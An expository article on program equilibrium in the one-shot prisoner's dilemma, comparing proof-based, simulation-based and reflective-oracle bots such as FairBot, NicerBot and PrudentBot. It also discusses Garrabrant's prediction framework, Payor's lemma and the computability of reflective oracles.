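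The argument would also work for the plain copying bot and threshold FairBot, since both always cooperate with an opponent that is certain to cooperate. Two threshold FairBots may defect against each other, depending on the oracle. But if a proof-based FairBot replaces one of them, both players should cooperate under every reflective oracle.

### What selects cooperation

All these versions of FairBot try to match their opponent's move, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would do that. Copies of ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other because every chain of simulations ends with an outright cooperation. If the chains ended with a defection, as in the altered tit for tat, the copies would defect.

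For proof-based bots, the outcome depends on which proof they look for. In the interview, Oesterheld points out that the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't depend on what the moves mean. Suppose a bot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this bot always defect against each other, by the same four-line proof with the moves exchanged. So the programmer has to make the bot search for a proof of the good outcome.

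Rewording the question in this way makes no difference to a bot with an oracle. A version of threshold FairBot could ask whether its opponent defects with probability above one half, and defect if so. This is the same rule as before, because an opponent that defects less than half the time cooperates more than half the time, so the two versions have the same three fixed points.

With proofs, it is possible that neither move has a proof, and the bot's code specifies what to do in that case. An oracle always gives an answer, so it leaves no such gap where Löb's theorem could apply. The outcome then depends on the oracle's choice, unless the programmer uses an ε to remove the bad fixed points, as in NicerBot. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes reflective oracles as perhaps a little in between the proof-based and simulation-based approaches.

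### What counts as robust

Game theorists call most of these bots more robust than the exact-copy program, but Oesterheld tells Filan that "robust" has no formal definition. Although he titled his 2018 paper "Robust program equilibrium", he doesn't regard this as a solution concept like Nash equilibrium. He recalls that a game theorist who visited his conference poster found the lack of a definition strange.

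These designs share the idea that a bot should respond to its opponent's behaviour, not to how the opponent's code is written. ε-grounded FairBot meets this standard, since it treats any two opponents with the same probability of cooperating the same way. Proof-based FairBot comes close, but it may defect against a cooperator whose cooperation it can't prove. An oracle bot responds only to a probability, but when there are several fixed points, which one the oracle picks may depend on details of the code.

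Oesterheld would also like small, harmless changes in behaviour to leave both players with good payoffs. He thinks it is unclear how a bot should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, and the bots do so quite differently. In the following comparison, ε is again 0.1.

| Bot | Its probability of cooperating | Its payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold FairBot | 1 | 2.85 | 3.05 |
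| ε-grounded FairBot or NicerBot | 0.955 | 2.895 | 2.915 |
| Proof-based FairBot | 0 | 3.85 | 0.05 |

Proof-based FairBot defects against an opponent that has a 5% chance of defecting, just as it does against one that always defects, because it can't prove that the opponent cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot only cooperates slightly less often. The opponent gains 0.05 by sometimes defecting but loses 0.135 because the bot cooperates less, so it would do better to always cooperate, though both players still earn nearly 3.

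### Simulating a whole history

The later work by Cooper and colleagues removes the limit of one simulation per run. Their programs take an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as input, so a program that simulates others can set the random numbers they get.

Each program first finds how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list starts with 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.005. Three numbers come before 0.005, so the program acts as though three rounds have already taken place. It reconstructs them as follows:

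- For round 1, it runs every program, including itself, on the list that starts at 0.005. These programs make their opening moves.
- For round 2, it runs them on the list that starts at 0.2.
- For round 3, it runs them on the list that starts at 0.4.

The program then chooses its move in response to this history. Each simulation receives a shorter list and therefore acts in an earlier round, so the process must end. A simulation has no information about whether later rounds follow, so it can't detect that it is only a simulation. Such programs can follow grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch, and can monitor any number of opponents.

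Many of the simulations are duplicates. If two players run this procedure with ten earlier rounds, a program makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, counting its own. But there are only two different simulations for each earlier round, so a program that stores its results needs only 21 runs. Without storage, the expected running time for two players is infinite when ε is below one half, even though they halt with probability 1. If the programs can choose their moves reasonably quickly, storing results makes the expected time finite, and it grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

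### Equilibria with and without shared randomness

The results for simulating programs depend on whether all players receive the same list of random numbers. If they do, the programs can sustain any payoffs that some joint lottery over the outcomes can produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to by punishing them. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this means more than 1 each. The result is close to what Tennenholtz achieved by comparing program texts, but it doesn't depend on exact copies.

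If each player has a separate list of random numbers, a program simulates the others using its own list, so the simulated moves may differ from those in the real game. This makes no difference when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's move. The prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs has this form, so simulating programs can sustain any payoffs above 1 that players can get by randomising independently.

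Other games are harder. In Cooper and colleagues' main example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any pirate can instead hire a lawyer. If two pirates do so, everyone gets 9. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, so the other two pirates can deter one only by hiring lawyers at the same time.

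With shared random numbers, both see the same simulated defection and respond together, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Without them, suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other pirates detects this in their own simulations with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16. Pirate 1 then expects at least

(1/4)(10 − 9/16) + (3/4)(14 − 5 · 9/16) = 10.75,

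which is better than the 10 from cooperating. The others could try to punish pirate 1 by defecting too, but pirate 1 would still expect about 10.66.

Running extra simulations helps in some games. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and can return $4 or keep everything. Player 2 keeps everything with probability g. If player 1 sends the money only when one simulation of player 2 returns the $4, player 2 expects (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars. This is 2.25 at g = 1/4 but only 2 at g = 0, so player 2 gains by sometimes keeping everything. If player 1 requires two independent simulations to return the $4, player 2 expects (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is never more than 2. The two simulations cause no halting problem here because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

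But Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot make full cooperation among the pirates an equilibrium. (They exclude programs that respond to another player's wrong move by running forever.) Any such program in effect acts in some random round and can respond only to deviations from earlier rounds. A pirate can therefore cooperate in early rounds and defect in late ones, which the others often fail to reach. It is still unknown exactly which equilibria simulating programs can reach without shared randomness.

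A reflective oracle would solve the pirates' problem without shared randomness, because it reports a probability rather than a sample. Suppose each pirate cooperates unless the oracle reports that another pirate defects with positive probability d. In that case, the pirate hires a lawyer with probability 2√d, or with certainty if d is above 1/4. Pirates who follow this rule never defect, so three of them always cooperate. If one pirate switches to a program that defects with probability d and otherwise cooperates, the probability that the other two both hire lawyers is 4d, up to a maximum of 1. The deviating pirate's expected payoff is 10 − 16d² if d is at most 1/4, and 9 if d is higher, so the pirate never gains by defecting.

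## Can a prediction-based bot avoid cooperating with unconditional cooperators?

NicerBot always cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 3. It would earn 4 by defecting, because CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent does. PrudentBot, which is proof-based, does defect against CooperateBot and earns the extra point. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* cites as a drawback that there is no obvious version of NicerBot that does the same. Garrabrant's post then describes a framework in which bots receive predictions about predictions. One of its bots defects against CooperateBot and still cooperates with its own copy.

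### Is it a mistake to cooperate with CooperateBot?

*Pavlov Generalizes* gives the example of a rock engraved with "I cooperate". The rock gains nothing from cooperation and can't respond to defection, so there seems to be no reason to cooperate with it. Filan similarly says in his interview with Oesterheld that most things in a program's environment are not agents, and that in real tournaments some people submit badly designed programs that one would want to exploit.

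Tolerating CooperateBots can also do harm indirectly. In a population of NicerBots and CooperateBots, everyone earns 3, so nothing discourages players from switching to CooperateBot. If a share u of the population has switched and ε is 0.1, a new DefectBot earns 4u + 1.3(1 − u) on average, which is more than 3 once u is above about 63%.

Oesterheld replies that the answer depends on who wrote the opponent's program. A strategic opponent might submit CooperateBot as part of a randomised plan. In one such plan, program 0 is CooperateBot, and each later program cooperates only with bots that cooperate with the program before it. The opponent submits program n with probability ε(1 − ε)^n.

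If a bot defects against program 0, it gains 1 with probability ε but loses 3 with probability ε(1 − ε), because program 1 then defects against it. With ε = 0.5, the expected gain is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.75. The same comparison applies at every level, so defecting doesn't increase the bot's expected payoff as long as ε is at most 2/3, which is also the limit for NicerBot.

Oesterheld doesn't expect to meet such plans in an ordinary tournament. He guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs there do nothing useful, and thinks a player should mostly try to exploit them. But he points out that tit for tat cooperates with CooperateBot, and that everyone considers tit for tat a reasonable strategy.

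### Testing an opponent in a single match

CooperateBot and a cooperating copy of NicerBot both cooperate with probability 1, so the oracle's report about the match doesn't distinguish them. They differ in what they would do if the prediction-based bot defected. In a repeated game, the bot could test this by defecting once and watching the response, but it can't in a one-shot game because it makes only one move.

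A bot with a reflective oracle can still use PrudentBot's test, which checks how the opponent would play against DefectBot. Suppose the bot defects if, according to the oracle, its opponent cooperates with DefectBot with probability above one half, and otherwise acts as NicerBot with a small ε. It then defects against CooperateBot and earns 4. A copy of the bot cooperates with DefectBot only with probability ε, so when two copies play each other, both pass the test, act as NicerBots and always cooperate, whichever reflective oracle they have.

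An opponent can pass this test by recognising a naive program such as DefectBot and treating it differently from the real player, a weakness that *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes in a similar test. For example, a program that defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program passes, although it would also cooperate if the bot defected.

Oesterheld calls such tests hacky because they look for particular kinds of CooperateBot. He and Filan discuss a more direct test, in which a proof-based bot defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". That condition holds for CooperateBot but not for the bot's own copy, which always makes the same move. However, as with PrudentBot's test, predicting this bot requires assuming that the proof system is consistent. Filan also finds it unclear what "a version of me that defects" would mean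 for bots that simulate or randomise.

### Predictions about predictions

In Garrabrant's framework, each player receives one sampled prediction as a string of C's and D's. The first letter is the opponent's predicted move, the second is the opponent's prediction of the player's move, the third is what the opponent predicts that the player predicts, and so on. For instance, if a player receives CDC, the opponent will cooperate even though it predicts that the player will defect.

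The predictions must be accurate. For example, the probability that player 1 receives a string starting with CC must equal the probability that player 2 receives a string starting with C and then cooperates.

A string may also be finite or empty. An empty string means the player has no prediction. This happens with probability zero in the actual game, but every strategy must still specify a move for it.

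The framework uses these moves to evaluate the game:

1. Pick one of the two players at random and give it the empty string. Write down its move.
2. Give the other player that one-letter string and write down its move.
3. Keep alternating between the players. Each receives all the moves so far in reverse order, with the latest move first.

This produces an endless sequence of moves. A player's probability of cooperating is the long-run share of C's among its moves, averaged over the random choices. The probability of each possible beginning of a prediction string is calculated the same way, from how often it occurs.

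Garrabrant restricts players to finite strategies, which look only at a fixed number of letters at the start of the string. Each new move then depends only on a limited number of recent moves, so the sequence is a Markov chain. He expects standard results about Markov chains to show that the frequencies converge, but gives no proof.

### ProbabilisticFairBot

The framework's version of FairBot is

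```
ProbabilisticFairBot(string):
    if string is empty:
        return C
    return the first letter of string
```

When two copies play, the first move is C and every later move copies the one before, so both cooperate with probability 1.

Against any opponent, the bot repeats the opponent's latest move after the start. Its long-run share of C's therefore equals the opponent's, so q equals r, as for the copying bot. This makes the bot unexploitable, and two copies are in equilibrium.

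If accurate prediction were the only requirement, two copies of the bot could cooperate with any shared probability, as two copying bots could. Each such probability is a fixed point, and the bots' moves on the empty string determine which one they reach. If both bots started with D, the sequence would be DDDD... and both would always defect. If one started with C and the other with D, the sequence would be CCCC... or DDDD... depending on which bot was randomly chosen to go first, so each would cooperate with probability one half.

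Bots that read only their opponent's probability face a conflict between being unexploitable and being sure to cooperate with a copy. ProbabilisticFairBot avoids this conflict because its code includes a move for the empty string. The evaluation procedure starts from that move, so the fixed point does not depend on an oracle.

### ProbabilisticPrudentBot

Garrabrant's second bot also uses the later letters:

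```
ProbabilisticPrudentBot(string):
    if string has at most 1 letter:
        return D
    if string has at most 3 letters:
        return C
    if string starts with CDC:
        return D
    if string is exactly CCCD or CCCDC:
        return D
    return the first letter of string
```

When it plays its own copy, the evaluation runs as follows.

| Move | String received | Reason for the move | Result |
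|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | At most 1 letter | D |
| 2 | D | At most 1 letter | D |
| 3 | DD | At most 3 letters | C |
| 4 | CDD | At most 3 letters | C |
| 5 | CCDD | First letter | C |
| 6 | CCCDD | First letter | C |

From then on, every string starts with CC and none of the exceptions applies, so the sequence is DDCCCC... The two initial D's do not affect the long-run frequencies, and both copies cooperate with probability 1.

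If ProbabilisticPrudentBot goes first against ProbabilisticFairBot, the sequence is also DDCCCC... If ProbabilisticFairBot goes first, it plays C on the empty string. ProbabilisticPrudentBot plays D on the string C, ProbabilisticFairBot copies the D, and ProbabilisticPrudentBot then receives DDC and plays C. ProbabilisticFairBot copies the C, so the sequence is CDDCCCC... Both bots again always cooperate in the long run.

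CooperateBot, however, doesn't respond to a defection. When ProbabilisticPrudentBot goes first, the sequence is DCCCDCDC...

| Move | Player | String received | Reason for the move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | Empty | At most 1 letter | D |
| 2 | CooperateBot | D | Always C | C |
| 3 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CD | At most 3 letters | C |
| 4 | CooperateBot | CCD | Always C | C |
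| 5 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CCCD | Exactly CCCD | D |
| 6 | CooperateBot | DCCCD | Always C | C |
| 7 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CDCCCD | Starts with CDC | D |
| 8 | CooperateBot | DCDCCCD | Always C | C |

Every later string that ProbabilisticPrudentBot receives starts with CDC, so it keeps defecting. If CooperateBot goes first, the sequence is CDCCCDCDC..., in which the exact string CCCDC triggers the defections. Either way, ProbabilisticPrudentBot earns 4 and CooperateBot earns 0.

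The later letters distinguish CooperateBot from the bot's own copy by showing that CooperateBot cooperates even when it predicts a defection. The bot is still unexploitable, because on strings of four or more letters it plays C only if the first letter is C.

The test catches only opponents that never defect. Suppose an opponent defects 1% of the time, regardless of what it predicts. When the opponent first defects after the opening moves, ProbabilisticPrudentBot copies the defection. From then on, ProbabilisticPrudentBot defects only when the opponent has just defected, so a string starting with CDC never occurs again. ProbabilisticPrudentBot therefore cooperates 99% of the time, and each player earns 2.98. It would earn 3.97 by always defecting. So someone who submits CooperateBot can avoid exploitation by adding a small chance of defection.

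So the outcome jumps as the opponent's rate of defection falls to zero. Garrabrant notes more generally that outcomes in this framework are not a continuous function of the strategies. The usual proof that a Nash equilibrium exists requires continuity, so he leaves open whether equilibria exist when the framework is extended to other games.

### Objections to the framework

A commenter on *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* shows that no algorithm can evaluate every pair of finite strategies. For any computer program, we can define a bot that cooperates only if the program halts in fewer steps than the length of the prediction string. This strategy is finite because the bot needs to read only about as many letters as the program takes steps to halt, or none if the program never halts, since the bot then always defects. In the long run, the bot cooperates exactly when the program halts,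 so an algorithm that evaluated all such games would solve the halting problem.

The commenter is fairly sure that the outcome is computable if each strategy has a provable limit on the number of letters it reads. Both of Garrabrant's bots have such a limit, so this objection doesn't affect whether they work, only how general the framework is.

A more serious problem is that real players would have to produce the predictions by working out the long-run behaviour of both programs. An opponent could then act as ProbabilisticFairBot on every finite string and defect on infinite ones. The evaluation procedure uses only finite strings, so its result would be cooperation, but the opponent would defect in the actual game if its prediction were an infinite string.

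To be safe, each player would need a proof that the other's strategy is finite and follows the framework. If both wait for such proofs, they face the same circularity as two proof-based FairBots and would need an argument like the one from Löb's theorem to resolve it. The commenter observes that they might as well use that argument to cooperate directly. This is a strong objection to the framework as a design for independent players, but it doesn't apply if a trusted device supplies the predictions.

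### Pavlov

Garrabrant calls his post hand-wavy and lists formalising it as the first open task. In *Pavlov Generalizes* (2019), Abram Demski looks for a different rule to build on. In a repeated game, a player using Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-switch, keeps exploiting a naive cooperator after defecting once, because the defection went well.

Demski describes a generalised version by Marden, Young and Pao, in which a player needs to see only its own payoffs. A contented player repeats its last action, and a discontented one acts at random. High payoffs make a player more likely to become contented, and inconsistent payoffs tend to make it discontented again. If the players rarely experiment, they eventually spend most of their time on actions that maximise the sum of their payoffs. But this can take an extremely long time, because they all have to become contented at the same moment.

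For one-shot games, Demski only sketches a rule. A player does what it predicts it will do if it expects a good outcome, and otherwise tries to make its self-prediction false. To make this exact, suppose a bot with a reflective oracle counts an expected payoff of at least 2 as good. If it expects a good payoff, it cooperates with its predicted probability q, and otherwise with probability 1 − q. Against CooperateBot, its payoff is at least 3, so every q is a fixed point and the bot may still cooperate. Against DefectBot, its payoff is never above 1, so q must be one half. The bot then earns 0.5 and DefectBot earns 2.5. Demski calls the Pavlov side "very sketchy" and thinks that rules like tit for tat may hold up better.

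### Simulating a test

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a setup formally related to nested predictions. Before moving, the players may together observe a simulation of their game, in which the simulated players may observe a deeper simulation, and so on. Each simulation produces its moves only after the deeper ones have finished, so the levels follow one another like rounds. The paper proves that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later payoffs count for less, so a player can use repeated-game strategies that test the opponent with a defection.

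The programs of Cooper and colleagues, which reconstruct a whole history of earlier rounds, can carry out such a test without a joint simulation device. Consider two rules:

- **Pavlov with an opening defection** defects in round 1 and then follows win-stay, lose-switch.
- **The testing rule** defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the opponent cooperated in both rounds, it defects from then on. Otherwise it cooperates in round 3 and then plays tit for tat.

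The table gives each program's expected payoff when ε is 0.1 for both players.

| Rule | Own copy | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov with an opening defection | 2.8 | 4 | 0.53 | 1.81 |
| Testing rule | 2.8 | 3.91 | 0.83 | 2.83 |

Pavlov and the testing rule both exploit CooperateBot and nearly always cooperate with their own copies. But Pavlov cooperates with DefectBot every other round, and it never settles into cooperation with tit for tat. The testing rule avoids both problems, and it loses less as ε gets smaller. With ε = 0.01, it earns 2.98 against its copy, 3.99 against CooperateBot and 0.98 against DefectBot.

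### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Other work tries to adapt the argument from Löb's theorem to players that use probabilities instead of proofs. Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced with "probable", so Demski's 2023 post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* instead uses a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma, a related result with a shorter proof.

Let B(x) mean that a system of reasoning gives statement x a probability above some fixed number c between 0 and 1. Demski assumes two rules:

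- If the system proves x, it also proves that x has probability 1.
- If it proves that x implies y, it also proves that x is no more probable than y.

The lemma states that if the system proves "B(if B(x), then x) implies x", then it proves x. The proof takes five steps:

1. If x is true, then "if B(x), then x" is true as well.
2. By the second rule, B(x) therefore implies B(if B(x), then x).
3. By assumption, B(if B(x), then x) implies x. Together with line 2, this shows that B(x) implies x.
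4. The system has now proved "if B(x), then x", so by the first rule it proves B(if B(x), then x).
5. By the assumption again, x is true.

Let E be the statement that both players cooperate, and suppose each player cooperates if B(if B(E), then E). Then B(if B(E), then E) implies E, so by the lemma both players cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets "if B(E), then E" as trustworthiness, meaning that the group cooperates if it is confident that it will.

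Demski was not sure that his rules are consistent when combined with the other usual laws of probability, because the system reasons about its own probabilities. Kumar (2023) claimed in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the rules hold in a logic by Christiano that is known to be consistent. Demski objected in the comments that Kumar's proof treats probability 1 as equivalent to provability. In Christiano's logic, the sentence "this sentence has probability below 1" gets probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note saying that the post's framing was somewhat confused, but that he still stood by some of its intuitions.

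Even if the lemma holds, the complaint about CooperateBot still stands. Against CooperateBot, E just means that the bot itself cooperates, so the lemma implies that it cooperates.

The rule is also unsafe against DefectBot. In that case E is provably false, so by the second rule it is no more probable than a contradiction. Given the usual law that a contradiction has probability 0, the system can prove that B(E) is false. It then proves "if B(E), then E", because an implication with a false condition is true. This meets the bot's requirement, so it cooperates and earns 0 while DefectBot earns 4. The proof-based version of the rule doesn't have this problem, because Peano arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency to reach the same conclusion.

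## What do these results assume about the oracle?

The existence theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to build one. The results about the bots also assume that both players consult the same oracle and that each can read the program its opponent will actually run.

### Approximating an oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could find the oracle's probability of answering 1 to any query, to any desired precision. A new liar machine could then run this program instead of querying the oracle. It would estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above one half. It would output 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise, so the oracle would be wrong about the machine in either case.

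This machine uses no randomness, so the oracle must predict its output with certainty. The estimate is precise enough for the machine to determine that prediction and do the opposite, which is the same contradiction the contrary program produced.

A weaker kind of computation is still possible. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces an endless series of estimates that converges to it, even if the program never indicates how close the current estimate is. For example, to estimate whether a program halts, we can run it for k steps and answer "yes" if it has stopped and "no" otherwise. As k grows, the answer changes at most once and ends up right. But while the program is still running, we can't tell whether "no" is the final answer.

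In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. They search through partial oracles. They number all possible queries, and a partial oracle of level k answers only the first k, with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ.

A program can test a partial oracle in finite time. It runs each machine in the first k queries for k steps and adds up the probabilities of its outputs. A run that needs more steps or makes a query outside the first k counts as having no output. The test also subtracts a small margin from the probability of each oracle answer to allow for rounding. The totals are therefore lower bounds on the machine's real probabilities, and the partial oracle fails only if one of these bounds contradicts an answer.

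At each level, the search adds an answer to one more query and adjusts the earlier answers by at most half the previous grid spacing. If no extension passes the test, the search backtracks. It never runs out of candidates, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a partial oracle that passes at every level. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search returns to it only finitely often and its choice there eventually becomes permanent. These permanent choices converge to a reflective oracle.

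For the original liar machine, which queries the oracle, this search converges on a fair coin flip. Wyeth and colleagues use a margin of 1/2ᵏ. Suppose k is 10, the liar machine's query is among the first ten, and the machine halts within ten steps. A partial oracle that answers 1 with probability 510/1024 fails, because the machine then outputs 1 with probability at least 513/1024, so the oracle should have answered 1 every time. The only probabilities that pass are 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024.

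Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also show that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. Their argument uses a machine that never halts. An oracle may assign any value to this machine, including one that no program can approximate.

Two copying bots give another example of a reflective oracle that isn't limit-computable. There is a reflective oracle for each shared probability q, but programs can approximate only countably many values of q, because there are only countably many programs. For any other q, the oracle can't be limit-computable, because otherwise a program could approximate q by binary search using the oracle's answers.

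### From an approximation to a usable algorithm

Anytime algorithms, which give a preliminary answer whenever we stop them, can approximate limit-computable oracles (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). But a player who has to move has no bound on the preliminary answer's error. The answer may still change after staying the same for a very long time.

The search is also far too slow. At level 10, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible answers, so there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ partial oracles. Even then, ten queries are too few for ten rounds of the copying procedure against every possible opponent.

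The search also does not look for good fixed points. For two threshold FairBots, the answers that lead to mutual defection pass every test, so a search that tries low probabilities first may return them.

The problem is much easier if we know in advance which programs will play. For example, Fallenstein and colleagues' construction from a game covers any finite list of queries with a limit on the number of calls. Two NicerBots that stop copying after ten rounds can each query 1,023 different thresholds, which gives 2,046 queries and a game with 2,046 × 21 = 42,966 players. Solving the two equations for q and r directly is simpler, but both methods need someone to do the analysis of the particular pair of programs that the oracle was supposed to do.

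### Limits on running time

Another possibility is an oracle that has to be right only about fast programs. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why a simple time limit fails. Suppose the limit depends on a program's input. A program with input n could simulate some long computation for n steps and, if it hasn't finished, ask the oracle what the same program would output on input 2ⁿ. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n steps, so no call breaks the limit. From n = 10, the next call allows 1,024 steps and the one after that about 10³⁰⁸, so the oracle would soon have to predict programs with any running time.

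The post solves this by setting one budget for a whole chain of nested calls. Only finitely many queries then fit within the budget, so consistent answers should exist by the same kind of equilibrium argument as before, and a program can compute them. The oracle can give any answer about programs that exceed the budget.

This oracle is computable, but computing it may be slow. With one query, we can find out whether a puzzle has a 100-bit solution by asking whether a program that guesses 100 random bits solves it with probability above 1/2¹⁰¹. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that does this for all such puzzles. The post's author describes the work as very preliminary, and a commenter adds that the existence proof isn't rigorous, though they expect it to work.

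The budget would also make slow programs as much of a problem as programs that never halt. A program could count to a huge number and then defect, and the oracle might still report that it cooperates. The rules would have to disqualify such programs, which is practical because a referee can check whether a program has exceeded a time limit.

### Two players with different oracles

Wyeth and colleagues say the results depend critically on the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle, and they find it hard to see how anyone could justify it. The literature on these bots doesn't seem to include an example of what happens when players use different oracles, but we can construct one from the definition of a reflective oracle.

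A reflective oracle is right about programs that consult that oracle. Suppose the two players have different reflective oracles. Player 1's oracle reports what player 2's program would do if it consulted player 1's oracle. In the real game, player 2's program consults player 2's oracle, so the report may be wrong.

The copying bot is unexploitable only when its opponent uses the same oracle. Suppose both players submit copying bots, but player 1's oracle picks the fixed point where both cooperate and player 2's picks the one where both defect. Both oracles are reflective, but player 1 always cooperates and player 2 always defects, so player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 4.

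Two NicerBots avoid this. Full cooperation is their only fixed point, so every reflective oracle must report it for this pair. Both players cooperate and earn 3 each, no matter which oracles they have.

This protection doesn't extend to opponents with which NicerBot has several fixed points. The table includes NicerBot against threshold FairBot, with ε = 0.1. In the "good" fixed point, both bots always cooperate. The "bad" one is mutual defection, or as close to it as the two bots can get.

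| Player 1 and player 2 | Player 1's oracle picks | Player 2's oracle picks | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copying bots | Good | Bad | 0 and 4 |
| Two NicerBots | Good (the only one) | Good (the only one) | 3 and 3 |
| NicerBot and threshold FairBot | Good | Bad | 0 and 4 |
| NicerBot and threshold FairBot | Bad | Good | 3.9 and 0.3 |

Even two NicerBots may no longer be a program equilibrium. For example, the machine M = O(M, 0.5) outputs the oracle's prediction of its own output. Suppose player 1's oracle always answers 1 to this query and player 2's always answers 0. If player 2 knows this, they can submit a program that uses the query to detect which oracle it is running with and cooperates only if the answer is 1. Player 1's oracle then reports that this program always cooperates, so player 1's NicerBot always cooperates too. In the real game, the program gets the answer 0 from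 player 2's oracle and defects, which gives player 2 the full payoff of 4.

Equally powerful oracles are therefore not enough, because each oracle must also be right about what the opponent does with the other oracle. For two copying bots, this again requires q = r, so the two oracles must have the same fixed point. Wyeth and colleagues face a similar problem when players have different sets of actions. Separate oracles would have to answer questions about each other consistently, so the paper uses a single oracle for all players' actions.

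They do suggest some cases where a shared oracle may be reasonable. One is a player that predicts both itself and its environment, since it can use the same oracle for both. More speculatively, they mention members of a common culture and the parts of a single mind.

Limit-computability also lets players in effect choose a single oracle by agreeing on one search procedure, including the order in which it tries partial oracles. This is still a prior agreement, like the one the exact-copy program needs, but it would serve every program instead of just one. It works only in the limit, because if one player stops the search before it backtracks and the other stops it afterwards, they may be using answers from different fixed points.

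### When the source code may be false

In the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore imagines that the players exchange their Gödel numbers before the game, but a player could give a false number. If a player shows CooperateBot's code but runs DefectBot, NicerBot cooperates and earns 0. The oracle doesn't prevent this, because it reports correctly on the program it was given.

Cooperation doesn't require certainty about the code, though. Suppose a player shows NicerBot's code but runs DefectBot, and the opponent, who has submitted NicerBot, discovers the real program with probability c. The cheating player earns 1 + 3ε if the opponent discovers it and 4 otherwise, which averages to

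4 − 3c(1 − ε).

The cheating player's expected payoff is no more than the 3 from honest cooperation if c, the chance of discovery, is at least 1/(3(1 − ε)). With ε = 0.1, a chance of about 37% is enough. Replacing DefectBot with a program that sometimes cooperates doesn't help the cheating player, because the player's expected payoff changes linearly with that program's probability of cooperating.

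This calculation assumes that NicerBot trusts the code it sees. A more suspicious version could allow for a probability s that its opponent is really running DefectBot. It would query the oracle about a machine that defects with probability s and otherwise runs the opponent's program. Two honest copies of this bot then cooperate with a probability q that satisfies

q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − s)q, so q = ε/(ε + s − εs).

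With ε = 0.1, a suspicion of s = 0.01 lowers q to about 0.92, and s = 0.1 lowers it to about 0.53. Each bot's suspicion makes it cooperate less, which leads the other to cooperate less too. The effect is stronger when ε is smaller, and with ε = 0.01, even s = 0.01 lowers q to about 0.5. Bots that act on their doubts therefore need very reliable checks, although moderately reliable ones are enough to deter a cheat.

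Fallenstein and colleagues concede that real players can't deduce the exact outcome of every action, and defend this kind of idealisation as a tractable first approximation. Later work on the grain of truth problem drops the assumption that players know each other's programs. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the strategies that the other players use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if players in an infinitely repeated game have such beliefs and choose the best response to them, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. The problem was to find a large class of strategies that also contains these best responses. The strategies that programs can compute with a shared reflective oracle form such a class.

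This result still relies on a shared oracle, and it doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a small example from *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on. The result also depends on players learning from each other's earlier moves, which don't exist in a one-shot game.
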